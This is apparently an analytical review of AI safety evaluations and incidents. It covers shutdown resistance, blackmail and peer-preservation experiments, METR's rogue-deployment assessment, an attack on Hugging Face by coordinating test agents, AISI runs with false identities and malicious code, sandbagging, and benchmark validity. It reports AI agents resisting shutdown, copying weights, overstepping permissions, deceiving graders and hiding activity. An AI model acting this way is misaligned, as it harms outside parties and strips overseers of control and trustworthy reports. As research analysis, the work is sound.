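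This makes blackmail much less likely in an ordinary office, but the experiment still has some value, because someone who urgently needs a job done may well write that nothing must get in the way. The scenario is also contrived because it supplies both a threat and an obvious means of countering it. A more informative version would bury the affair among thousands of dull emails and give the agent a legitimate way to object to the shutdown. If the agent still chose blackmail, the result would be harder to dismiss as a response to an obvious hint.

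### Agents that protect other agents

Potter and colleagues at two University of California campuses tested whether agents would prevent another AI system from being shut down, a behavior they call peer preservation. Kahn describes scenarios in which one model, the critic, evaluates a second model or manages the server that holds that model's weights. If the critic does its job faithfully, the company shuts the second model down.

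All seven models in the study protected their peers at significant rates. They inflated scores, disabled shutdown mechanisms, copied weights to other servers, or behaved properly only when they believed people were watching. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had worked well with the peer. Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights in up to 97% of trials. In one scenario, the model acting as critic was allowed to move only recently updated files off a server, and the peer's weights were too old to qualify. Gemini 3 Pro copied the weight file and gave it a new date. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly declined to take part in the shutdown and asked for an appeals process for its peer.

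Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that the prompts did not stress the importance of completing the task, so the explanation for the blackmail results doesn't directly apply here. The models' resistance to their own shutdown also rose when a peer was present. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials on average with a peer, and in 1% without one.

*Peer Preservation in LLMs* repeated the tests on five of the models, with 50 runs per condition. In most scenarios it confirmed that models protect their peers, and do so more when the two have worked well together. The size of the effect was less stable, with GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 within ten percentage points of the original rates but Gemini 3 Flash more than 20 points away. When the original team reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up, they also got different numbers, possibly because Google had updated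 the model. The 99.7% figure is therefore best treated as a result for one version of the model.

The replicators also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose his job after a bad evaluation. The models protected him about as much as they had the AI peer, so loyalty among AI systems is a poor explanation. A general reluctance to harm whoever is under evaluation fits better, and safety training could plausibly produce it. Potter and colleagues list an overgeneralised idea of harm as one possible explanation, along with role-play and patterns in the training data.

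Critics quoted by Axios suspect that the experiment's structure produced the result and that the models may have recognised that they were in a simulation, according to AnIntent's *Why AI Peer-Preservation Is the Alignment Problem Companies Are Not Ready For*. Yujin Potter replied that the team had "never argued the model has genuine peer-preservation motivation". The team found that Gemini 3.1 Pro frequently copied out weights in scaffolds that companies use, but the company and files in those tests were still fictional.

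For a company that uses one agent to check another, the inflated score matters more than the agent's motive. Training may also reduce one kind of misbehavior while increasing another. The replication study compared three stages of training in a small open model after it had learned to use tools. Copying weights fell from 9.1% to 2.8%, while behaving well only under observation rose from 0.7% to 5.0%. The total hardly changed, so a developer who tracked only copying would have wrongly concluded that the training had worked.

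### Which harms the results bear on

*ShutdownMod* is most directly relevant to overreach during ordinary work, specifically when an agent continues after being told to stop. An agent that ignores a stop order during a database migration can destroy records without having any hidden goal. The harm depends on the agent ignoring an order only if somebody notices the problem in time. Otherwise, the agent may do the damage before anyone tells it to stop.

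How often agents would ignore a stop order depends on how often people interrupt them. If a company's agents carry out a million tasks a month and people order a stop in one task out of a hundred, the agents receive 10,000 stop orders. At the 1.4% rate measured on SWE-chat, they would ignore 140 of those orders, and at 0.3%, they would ignore 30. Most of the ignored orders would result in a few unwanted edits, but some might involve a payment system or a hospital's records.

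Such cases could exist even when the measured rate is zero. Four models had no failures in 3,000 SWE-chat tests each, but those tests came from only 50 sessions. If the sessions were a random sample, up to 6% of all sessions could still be the kind in which the model fails.

Refusing an order is not enough to cause a loss of control, because a person can still end the agent's process or switch off the machine without its cooperation. Agents in a rogue deployment, or copies replicating outside a company, have to defeat those measures or avoid being given the order. Palisade's script and the blackmail scenario come closer to testing this, because the agent acts against the shutdown mechanism or the person in charge of it. But the script was unprotected, and there was no real supervisor to respond.

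Low rates matter in these scenarios for a different reason. Suppose a company orders 1,000 copies of an agent to stop, and each copy independently ignores the order with a probability of 0.3%. The chance that at least one carries on is

1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

If one copy keeps running inside a data centre, staff can find it and end its process, but a copy running outside the company could start new ones if it were able to replicate. The copies may also all respond to a shutdown message in the same way. If they all reject it because it is unsigned, none will stop, and sending it again won't help.

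Peer preservation is relevant to the threat of AI research outrunning oversight, specifically when a company uses AI systems to check other AI systems. A lenient AI reviewer could approve a flawed model even though both systems would stop when told to. These experiments provide little evidence about cyberattacks.

A low rate of resistance shows that a model stops in the tested settings when the order is clear. It is weak evidence of how a model that acquired harmful goals during training would behave, because the agents in these experiments were mostly pursuing tasks that someone had given them. Biyani and colleagues suggest running their test on models deliberately trained to have such goals. If those models stopped as readily as ordinary ones, a low rate would be more reassuring.

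Reports from real use could fill part of the gap, but companies decide which incidents to publish. OpenAI acknowledged in September 2026 that it had not disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Outside researchers had found about 17,000 posts on a dormant German software wiki. OpenAI promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour. If the framework covered the number of stop orders ignored and the total number given, outsiders could compare how often agents ignore stop orders in real use with the rates in these tests.

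A high rate of resistance shows that a developer can't rely on telling the model to stop. The developer needs a way to end the agent's processes from outside, and has to keep the agent from gaining access to that mechanism. The result doesn't establish that the model wants to survive, or that it could withstand people determined to switch it off.

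## A threat model assessed as a whole: rogue deployments inside AI companies

Most agent tests measure one step of a threat model, or one ability that several steps need. Judging whether agents could start a rogue deployment inside an AI company requires combining such results with facts about the company's computers, permissions and safeguards. METR did this for four companies in its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. Two months later, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, so we can compare METR's assessment with what agents later did.

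### How METR assessed four companies

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the assessment, which covers 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out while it works). The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the models were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided which of its non-public facts METR could publish.

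Testing a model alone can't show how much freedom the company gives it. The same model is more dangerous if it can start jobs on the company's computers without approval than if a person has to confirm each one. METR therefore assessed companies, and designed the assessment so that it could be repeated periodically without waiting for a new model to be released.

On means, METR found that agents could do the technical work of a small rogue deployment. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a podcast episode about the assessment, explains that an agent could take roughly as much computing power as the employee it worked for could use, set up machines to run agents, and hide this from a casual look. Stealing a model's weights would have been harder at Anthropic and OpenAI, where two people have to approve access to them.

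Keeping a deployment hidden for weeks requires good strategy, and agents were weak at it. A METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic, playing a hostile Claude, wrote down 16 attack strategies that would work there and 16 that wouldn't. Anthropic's best internal models scored close to chance at telling them apart. Recognising a good plan is usually easier than inventing one, so this is evidence that the models could not have planned such an attack. But with only 32 strategies, a model that classified 20 correctly could still have been guessing, so the test can't rule out a modest ability.

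Agents were also poor at making money. Claude Opus 4.7 received $5,000, internet access and four days to earn as much as it could. It earned nothing in any of four runs.

The most plausible motive was to finish a task. 80,000 Hours describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 was told to solve a problem using GPT-3.5, but the account it was supposed to use had run out of credit. After noting that the scorer checked only the outputs, the model searched online for a free AI model and used that. An agent that runs out of computing power partway through a task could take more for the same reason. In another case, a model that had found the answer key deliberately made its answer worse, because a perfect score might have looked suspicious.

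As for opportunity, the companies' monitoring had weaknesses. But an agent would need to take many actions to do serious damage, so METR's researcher expected Anthropic to catch a hostile agent within days or, at most, weeks.

METR therefore considered only small rogue deployments plausible. It judged that agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running through a high-priority effort to shut it down. In the six-step chain for this threat model, this means agents could plausibly complete the second step, starting unmonitored copies, but not the fifth, withstanding a shutdown. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

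### Why incidents counted for more than staged tests

To judge motive, METR collected incidents of agent misbehavior from system cards, companies' private reports and its own hardest tasks. It rated each incident for overreach and for deceptiveness. Deceptiveness covers what the agent did to avoid detection, such as lying to users, erasing evidence or choosing a method because it was less likely to be noticed. An incident can rate high on one measure and low on the other, as when an agent breaks out of its sandbox but openly reports it (high overreach), or stays within its permissions but invents a test result (high deceptiveness).

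METR gave little weight to propensity benchmarks or staged demonstrations of misbehaviour. The shutdown experiments show why this is reasonable. Changing a prompt's wording could increase or eliminate the behaviour, and a model may detect that a scenario is artificial. Unlike real incidents, staged scenarios are also scripted to give the model both the temptation and the means to misbehave.

However, a collection of incidents can't show how common a behaviour is. Ten known cases of agents erasing evidence could come from a thousand tasks or from a billion. Companies also decide which cases to report, and they can report only those they notice. Many of the incidents in METR's collection happened during evaluations, so they are partly artificial, as staged tests are. On one programming task, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts, but only when METR made the task hard enough.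 The rates in companies' own system cards are much lower.

Incidents are therefore good evidence that a behaviour can occur without a script, but staged tests are better for finding out what makes it more or less likely. A tester can use both by recreating the circumstances of an incident and changing them one at a time.

METR also considered the incentives that training creates, the companies' own attempts to provoke misbehaviour, and experiments on models deliberately trained to misbehave. It also considered that it knew of no egregious attempts to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. This is reassuring only to the extent that somebody would have noticed such attempts.

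### The limits of a voluntary assessment

Any of the companies could have left the exercise silently before approving its non-public information for publication, so readers can't tell whether another company took part and withdrew. If one did, the four that remained may give too favourable a picture of the industry.

The companies could also remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR noted a removal only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions, and some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR says it made these choices partly because it needs good working relationships with the companies.

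However, the companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR considers this an improvement on earlier arrangements. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor changes in response.

These omissions probably made the companies look better. They give little reason to doubt that small rogue deployments were plausible, since METR reached this conclusion despite them. They could be a bigger problem for the more reassuring conclusion, that agents could not make a deployment robust, but that conclusion rests largely on agents' weakness at strategy, which METR tested directly.

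The assessment also describes a single month. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI uses a benchmark called ExploitGym to test models' skill at cyberattacks. Each agent has to break into a target program through a specified vulnerability and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. Each was supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they could all install software from the same internal store.

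Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model. Agents given such tasks began looking for other ways to pass and discovered that they could use the software store to leave each other messages. The unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed there.

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behavior. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

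Within hours, the agents worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they believed the scorer would read the records of their actions and reject flags obtained this way. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so they could have submitted the flags and passed. Instead, they spent days trying to find out how the scorer worked and how to deceive it. They attacked Hugging Face, hoping its private data would help. According to OpenAI, they ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

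The investigators had AI agents sort the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
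| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These reasons fit METR's earlier finding that agents overreach to complete tasks. Two thirds wanted infrastructure or login details, which also shows how a narrow goal can lead an agent to gather resources with many uses. Some agents risked their own chance of passing to run experiments for the others. This is only weak evidence against a wish for self-preservation, because many of those agents thought they could no longer pass.

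The agents identified their actions as going beyond their instructions. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server". A few held back, including one that refused to join what it called malicious activity and another that stopped a plan to email a researcher under false pretences. Most continued, and one justified this by noting that its task was impossible and that its peers were doing the same. Between three and six of the agents in about 1,300 transcripts considered alerting a person, but none did.

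Agents falsified records in at least 96 transcripts. All the falsifications that Wijk and colleagues found were small trials meant to deceive the automatic scorer. The investigators found only rare and weak attempts to avoid detection by people, although they can't rule out better-hidden ones.

Much of this relies on analysis by agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, because people could not have read so many long transcripts in six days. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, and the investigators worry that the model described the attackers' reasoning too charitably. OpenAI also chose the period under investigation and could remove non-public information.

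### From an incident to a propensity

Estimates of how inclined the agents were to attack depend on which agents are counted. Wijk and colleagues identified 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90% of them joined in. These agents had found a group already looking for ways to cheat. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the 700 attackers were at most 3.5% of the total, but that total includes many agents that could have solved their tasks honestly or that never found the board.

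A test that runs agents in isolation would miss this group effect. It could also miss the rare agent that starts a group. If only one agent in 10,000 would set up a message board, a test with 100 agents would almost certainly not include such an agent, but a launch of 20,000 would have about an 86% chance of including at least one. In July, agents set up two boards within about five hours, and the founder of the second didn't know about the first.

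The investigation did not cover how training produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants full investigations, which could take weeks or months, to examine both.

OpenAI's own review suggests that one cause was training, in which agents had sometimes earned rewards for getting round broken tools or copying hidden answers. One agent that had to recreate a software library gained access to the original and submitted an exact copy, which the scorer accepted. In a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack, agents increasingly probed systems they were not supposed to use. OpenAI had also trained its models to work together through an official tool, and thinks they generalised this to unofficial channels.

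After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often models compromise outside systems during ExploitGym tasks. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the scaffold and system prompt of OpenAI's products. How often incidents happen therefore depends on the setting as much as the results of staged tests do. The result is reassuring for customers, but less so about a rogue deployment, which would start inside the company, where the July agents ran without those protections.

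### Whether the agents could persist

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. In May, the agents first used the software store to exchange messages. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run but decided not to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that the company missed or did not act on.

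After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken over the store with administrator rights. It took the store offline, blocked the weaknesses it knew of and replaced it with an empty one. But the managers responsible did not realise how important the messages were. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were exchanging messages again the next day.

The practice survived because new agents rediscovered it, which didn't require any agent to resist its own shutdown. OpenAI had trained the main model while the earlier board was running. A company that removes every misbehaving agent may therefore see the same behaviour from the next batch if it keeps using the same model.

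The attack gives little evidence of how well agents withstand a determined opponent. Early on 12 July, a large share of the attacking agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that the investigators' analysis identified as the main coordinators, and nobody has explained why. When Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July, some found that their login details no longer worked and decided to wait.

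The activity continued inside OpenAI. On 19 July, agents based on a different internal model found keys that earlier agents had left and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI began containing the incident the next day, when it also recognised the connection with Hugging Face. It stopped the tests and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 25 July, it had stopped all training and use of the main model, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the same family.

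This fits METR's judgement that agents could not withstand a high-priority shutdown. The earlier clean-up gives reason for caution about METR's judgement on hiding, because investigators missed an important part of the agents' activity when they looked into it, even though the agents made little effort to hide from people.

### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

In late July, the UK AI Security Institute tested seven models on simulated networks. It had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs:

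| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to persuade one of them to accept the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new name. The maintainer refused the code. The institute found no resulting real-world harm, but says several cases came close to causing it.

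The rate of nine runs in 43 (21%) is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on a public website that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions were part of one agent's sustained activity. Some prompts also contained mistakes that led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within its limits, although agents misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

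The evidence that the agents knew they were overstepping is weaker here than in the Hugging Face attack. Nobody had specifically told them not to use the internet this way or deceive people, and the institute can't be certain when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. But the agent's attempts to disguise its activity show that it could respond, at least in a simple way, to a suspicious opponent.

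The institute noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. No agent tried to break out of its sandbox or attack the institute's own systems. A week later, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the institute and another testing organisation had found more cases of models trying to compromise outside systems, sometimes successfully.

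### Which steps occurred, and which tests had measured them

Neither incident was a rogue deployment in METR's sense, since people had started the agents and knew that they were running. What nobody had permitted was what the agents did. Still, parts of the chain occurred:

| Step in a rogue deployment | Hugging Face attack | AISI's runs | Earlier evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company provides computing power and access to weights | Computing power only | Computing power only | Facts about the company, which no agent test measures |
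| The agent starts unmonitored copies | No, OpenAI launched the agents | No, AISI launched the agents | METR judged this plausible |
| It hides them | Little effort to hide from people, but staff overlooked the messages | One agent used false identities with outsiders | METR found agents weak at stealth |
| The copies secure more resources | Agents took over outside machines and gained administrator rights | Agents reused accounts that others had left | Tests of hacking and of obtaining computers |
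| They withstand a shutdown | The board returned after the first clean-up, but OpenAI later contained the agents | No, all runs ended within an hour | METR's judgement, based partly on weak strategy |
| They cause a catastrophe | No | No | Tests of parts of the work, such as long software tasks |

The Hugging Face attack matches the chain for overreach during ordinary work much more closely. Agents received a task, met an obstacle, knowingly went around it, went unnoticed for too long and compromised another company's systems. The institute's runs followed the same chain up to the last step, though there is doubt about what the agent knew. In both incidents the "ordinary work" was a cyberattack exercise, so the agents already had instructions to look for weaknesses. Many office tasks would not include such instructions.

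Earlier tests had measured much of what the overreach required. Cyber evaluations had shown that models could find and exploit vulnerabilities, and METR's June assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol had found an unusually high rate of cheating. But METR's assessment in February and March came too early to include the main model used in the attack. The time-horizon tasks involved no other agents, so they could not have shown that hundreds of agents would organise themselves around a shared way to cheat. One of the three investigators writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the attack was "a major warning shot".

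A better test would give groups of agents impossible tasks and a shared system they could use to communicate. Testers could compare them with agents working alone, and with groups that also have a simple way to report a broken task to a person. Some of the agents in July considered reporting what they had found but saw no one to tell. If cheating fell sharply once agents could report the problem, companies would have an easy way to reduce it. If cheating stayed the same, they would have to change the training or prevent agents from communicating with each other.

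## Whether the tests measure what they claim to

METR's time-horizon tasks did not reveal that hundreds of agents would organise themselves to cheat, but they weren't designed to. A test has a more serious flaw if it fails to measure the property its designers intended it to measure. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it claims to measure. A maths exam full of long word problems has low construct validity for a gifted mathematician who is still learning English, because her mark depends mostly on her reading.

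Construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what it claims to, is an idea from psychology, where nobody can observe a trait such as extraversion directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) cites a 1955 paper by Cronbach and Meehl for the idea, and argues that people ultimately want reliable estimates of what models can do, and that benchmarks are only a means to get them. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 language model benchmarks, found widespread gaps that undermine construct validity.

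For tests of agents, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, set two conditions. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability in question. Outcome validity means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent has solved the task. Each condition can fail in two directions:

| | The agent looks weaker than it is | The agent looks stronger than it is |
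|---|---|---|
| Task validity fails | Poor scaffold, impossible task, deliberate underperformance | Leaked answers, shortcuts, an environment that is too simple |
| Outcome validity fails | The grader rejects correct work | The grader accepts wrong or missing work |

Test errors that hide ability undermine inability arguments, because a developer may conclude that a model can't do something when it can. Errors that inflate ability lead people to see a danger too early or to trust an agent with work it can't do.

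### Weak elicitation

The UK AI Security Institute spent two weeks improving the scaffold around a leading model for its cyber tasks. It refined the instructions, improved the command-line tool and restructured the program for longer tasks. The institute reports that the success rate on its development tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points, with no change to the model. The gain might be smaller on tasks that were not used to tune the scaffold.

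The new scaffold also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised one needed. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make about seven times as many attempts.

Two weeks is short compared with the months or years outsiders have to experiment with a model after its release. The institute acknowledges that it may underestimate what models can do. It often can't fine-tune them (train them further on examples), doesn't give them as much computing power as they could use, and doesn't always build a special scaffold. An inability argument that rests on a narrow margin, such as a score a few points below a danger threshold, is therefore weak.

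### Sandbagging

An agent may also do badly on purpose. The institute confirmed that models can underperform when prompted to, and that even open-weight models several generations behind the frontier can do so subtly.

One study tested two ways of detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Black-box monitors examine the model's answers and written reasoning. Deception probes are small classifiers that look for signs of sandbagging in the model's internal activity. In small models, the probes worked on easy and hard tasks alike, while the monitors became less accurate as tasks got harder. Both methods lost accuracy on a longer task in which a larger model had to use tools. This is probably because models make more unintentional mistakes on hard tasks, and a monitor can't easily tell these from deliberate ones.

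The institute also ran a monitor over more than 2,700 transcripts from its past tests and found no model reasoning about an intention to underperform. This is somewhat reassuring about the models of 2025, but the monitor could detect sandbagging only if it left traces in what the model wrote.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested detection methods against a red team that was trying to defeat them. The red team prepared five models. Two did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the researchers confirm that the models still had the ability. The other three kept their full ability but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that might make them look suspicious.

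A blue team then had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers. It flagged all three honest models and missed one of the two sandbaggers, so it classified one of the five models correctly. Guessing by coin toss would have classified 2.5 correctly on average. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, the team classified two of the five correctly.

Training was much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training on a single correct demonstration of a test question restored the sandbaggers' full performance. It sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Testers who only want to measure what a model can do can train every model this way and use the higher score, without determining which ones were sandbagging.

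This remedy requires the right to fine-tune the model, which the UK AI Security Institute often lacks. The demonstration also has to come from the same kind of task as the test, because training on other tests did not work. For a research project lasting months, there may be no correct solution available to demonstrate. Taylor and colleagues add that models with an artificial password may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag to protect a goal of their own.

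### Faulty graders and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from real software projects. The agent sees a description of the problem and changes the code, and hidden tests then check the change. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each of these problems, and 59.4% had serious flaws.

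In 35.5% of the audited problems, the hidden tests required implementation details that the description never mentioned. One test required a function called get_annotation, so a correct solution failed if it used any other name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. For example, one description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, while the tests covered three.

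Leaked answers have the opposite effect from those flaws and make agents look stronger. The problems and their solutions are public, and many companies train models on the projects the problems come from. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each sometimes reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of a problem. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only the problem's identification number. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, it recalled from the software's release notes a parameter that the tests required but the problem didn't mention.

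The two errors partly cancel out, so a score is hard to interpret. Of the 138 problems, 82 are flawed. If the rest of the benchmark is sound, an agent without leaked knowledge could solve about 418 of the 500 problems, or 84%, plus any flawed ones on which it guessed correctly. The best score when OpenAI published its audit was 80.9%. An agent that scored 95% would have to pass at least 57 flawed problems, more likely from memory than through skill.

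OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. AI agents and researchers judged 200 of the tasks broken in one review, and software engineers judged 249 broken in another.

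A pass rate of 80.3% means that 587 tasks were passed. Even the lower count of broken tasks leaves only 531 sound ones, so at least 56 of the passes were on broken tasks. Weak tests that accept incomplete work can explain many of these passes, since the engineers judged such tests to be the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark. Copying may explain others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking service Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models took solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

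### A checklist for agent benchmarks

Such faults are also common in other fields. Zhu and colleagues examined ten popular agent benchmarks and found that seven had problems with task validity and seven with outcome validity. In τ-bench, where agents handle customers' requests to an airline, some requests are impossible by design, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. An agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o did. On SWE-Lancer, a coding benchmark, an agent could score 100% without completing any task.

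The same error can occur in shutdown tests, because an agent that does nothing never disobeys an order to stop. Biyani and colleagues therefore recorded empty replies as "no decision" rather than as stops.

Zhu and colleagues based the Agentic Benchmark Checklist on the faults they found. Under the checklist, testers should clear leftover data between tasks, keep the answers out of the agent's reach, and show with a working solution that every task is possible. They should also investigate odd patterns, such as an agent that fails easy tasks but solves hard ones. When Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, it reduced the overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points.

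*Automating ML for Science* (2026) tests whether agents can improve on published machine learning results, and it shows how testers can follow the checklist. The agent under test can't access the final test data. A separate agent computes the score, and another checks every record for cheating. The main gap is that no human researchers tried the same tasks, so a reader can't tell how an expert would have done.

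One item on the checklist conflicts with some threat models. Zhu and colleagues recommend freezing the environment when a benchmark is released so that scores are comparable, but a victim's security team changes the environment during an attack. A test with live defenders can't be frozen, and its results will vary with who is on duty. Testers probably need both a frozen test to compare models and a live one to find out how much the frozen one leaves out.

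Realism affects safety tests as well as capability tests. Li and colleagues catalogued 40 benchmarks of agent safety and found that most use closed, constrained environments, and that the environment's realism systematically affects how safe agents appear. They also cite ToolEmu, a benchmark of harmful mistakes with tools, in which 68.8% of the failures identified would also be risks in the real world. If that is typical, nearly a third of such failures may be products of the test.

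### Agents that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is in a test. Researchers measure it in several ways, none of them satisfactory.

The simplest way to check whether a model can recognize a test is to show it a transcript and ask whether it comes from one. Needham and colleagues (2025) found that models answer better than chance. However, recognizing a test from a transcript is a different skill from noticing one while taking it. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) points out that a program can sort indoor from outdoor photographs without being able to tell where its own computer is.

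Researchers can also search a model's written reasoning for remarks such as "this looks like a test". Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 voiced suspicions of this kind. This method detects suspicion during the test, but it misses any that the model doesn't write down.

Biyani and colleagues instead had AI judges estimate how likely each transcript was to be a test. Even genuine sessions got an average score of 0.81, so the absolute scores mean little. But the shutdown tests built from real developers' sessions scored almost the same, which suggests they were about as convincing to those judges as real work.

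The most informative method is to change only the signs that a situation is a test and see whether the agent acts differently. This measures the effect on behaviour directly, without relying on what the model writes about being tested. The UK AI Security Institute saw models notice a test and change their behaviour in a few of its 2,700 transcripts, too few to estimate reliably how often this happens.

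Recognising a test affects a capability test less than a propensity test, because the model has been told to do its best and knowing it is being tested doesn't make a hard problem easier. The score drops only if the model sandbags or becomes overcautious, as Claude Fable 5.2 perhaps did with its vending machine. A propensity test measures what the agent chooses to do, and the agent can choose differently if it believes somebody is watching.

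An agent that misbehaves in 5% of real tasks, but never when it recognises a test, will misbehave in only 0.5% of tests if it recognises nine out of ten. Tests can also overstate misbehaviour, because a model that thinks a scenario is a game or fiction may do things it would not do to a real company. Without knowing which effect is stronger, testers can't correct the score by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

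### The comparison with ape language

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that research on scheming repeats the mistakes of attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Such stories persuaded many people that apes could form sentences. The psychologist Herb Terrace had shared the enthusiasm, but when he recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, he found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it, and that Nim's longest sequence, of 16 signs, was a repeated request for an orange.

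Summerfield and colleagues see the same reliance on anecdotes in AI research. In a much-repeated story, GPT-4 pretended to be blind so that a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. People who repeat the story usually leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and operated the web browser for the model.

Critics also object that many experiments lack a control condition. In one well-known study, researchers told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and the models did, as one would expect of any model that follows instructions. In another, researchers counted how often models cheated at chess. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, which is clearly cheating, but the study also counted unexpected moves as cheating, and these may simply have been bad moves.

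Another criticism is that without a theory of what would count as scheming, a menacing story can make ordinary confusion look sinister. Summerfield and colleagues imagine a model that is instructed to recommend one dessert and then learns that another is better. Nobody would worry if it wavered, but a model that wavers between finishing its task and shutting down may be doing the same thing. Google DeepMind's experiments on ambiguous shutdown instructions later gave this suggestion some support.

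Finally, they object to words such as "pretend" and "willing". They compare a language model to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly without being one.

One well-documented case is enough to refute a claim that something never happens. If a developer says its agents always obey an order to stop, a single clear refusal disproves that, even without a control group. Summerfield and colleagues accept that anecdotes can show what is possible, but want to know whether the behaviour recurs. A single instance may be an honest mistake, as when a tennis player wrongly calls one ball out. The two positions are compatible as long as researchers don't present a possible behaviour as a common one.

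Contrived scenarios have a similar defence. Loading a beam until it breaks tells an engineer something useful, even though the test doesn't predict ordinary traffic. The blackmail experiments are useful in the same way, but their percentages describe how models behaved in contrived scenarios. Newspapers often reported them as if they described office assistants in general.

Summerfield and colleagues rightly reject the reply that people should accept weaker evidence when the possible harm is catastrophic. A government can prepare for a danger that has a 5% probability, but it should not call the probability 50% to justify the preparations.

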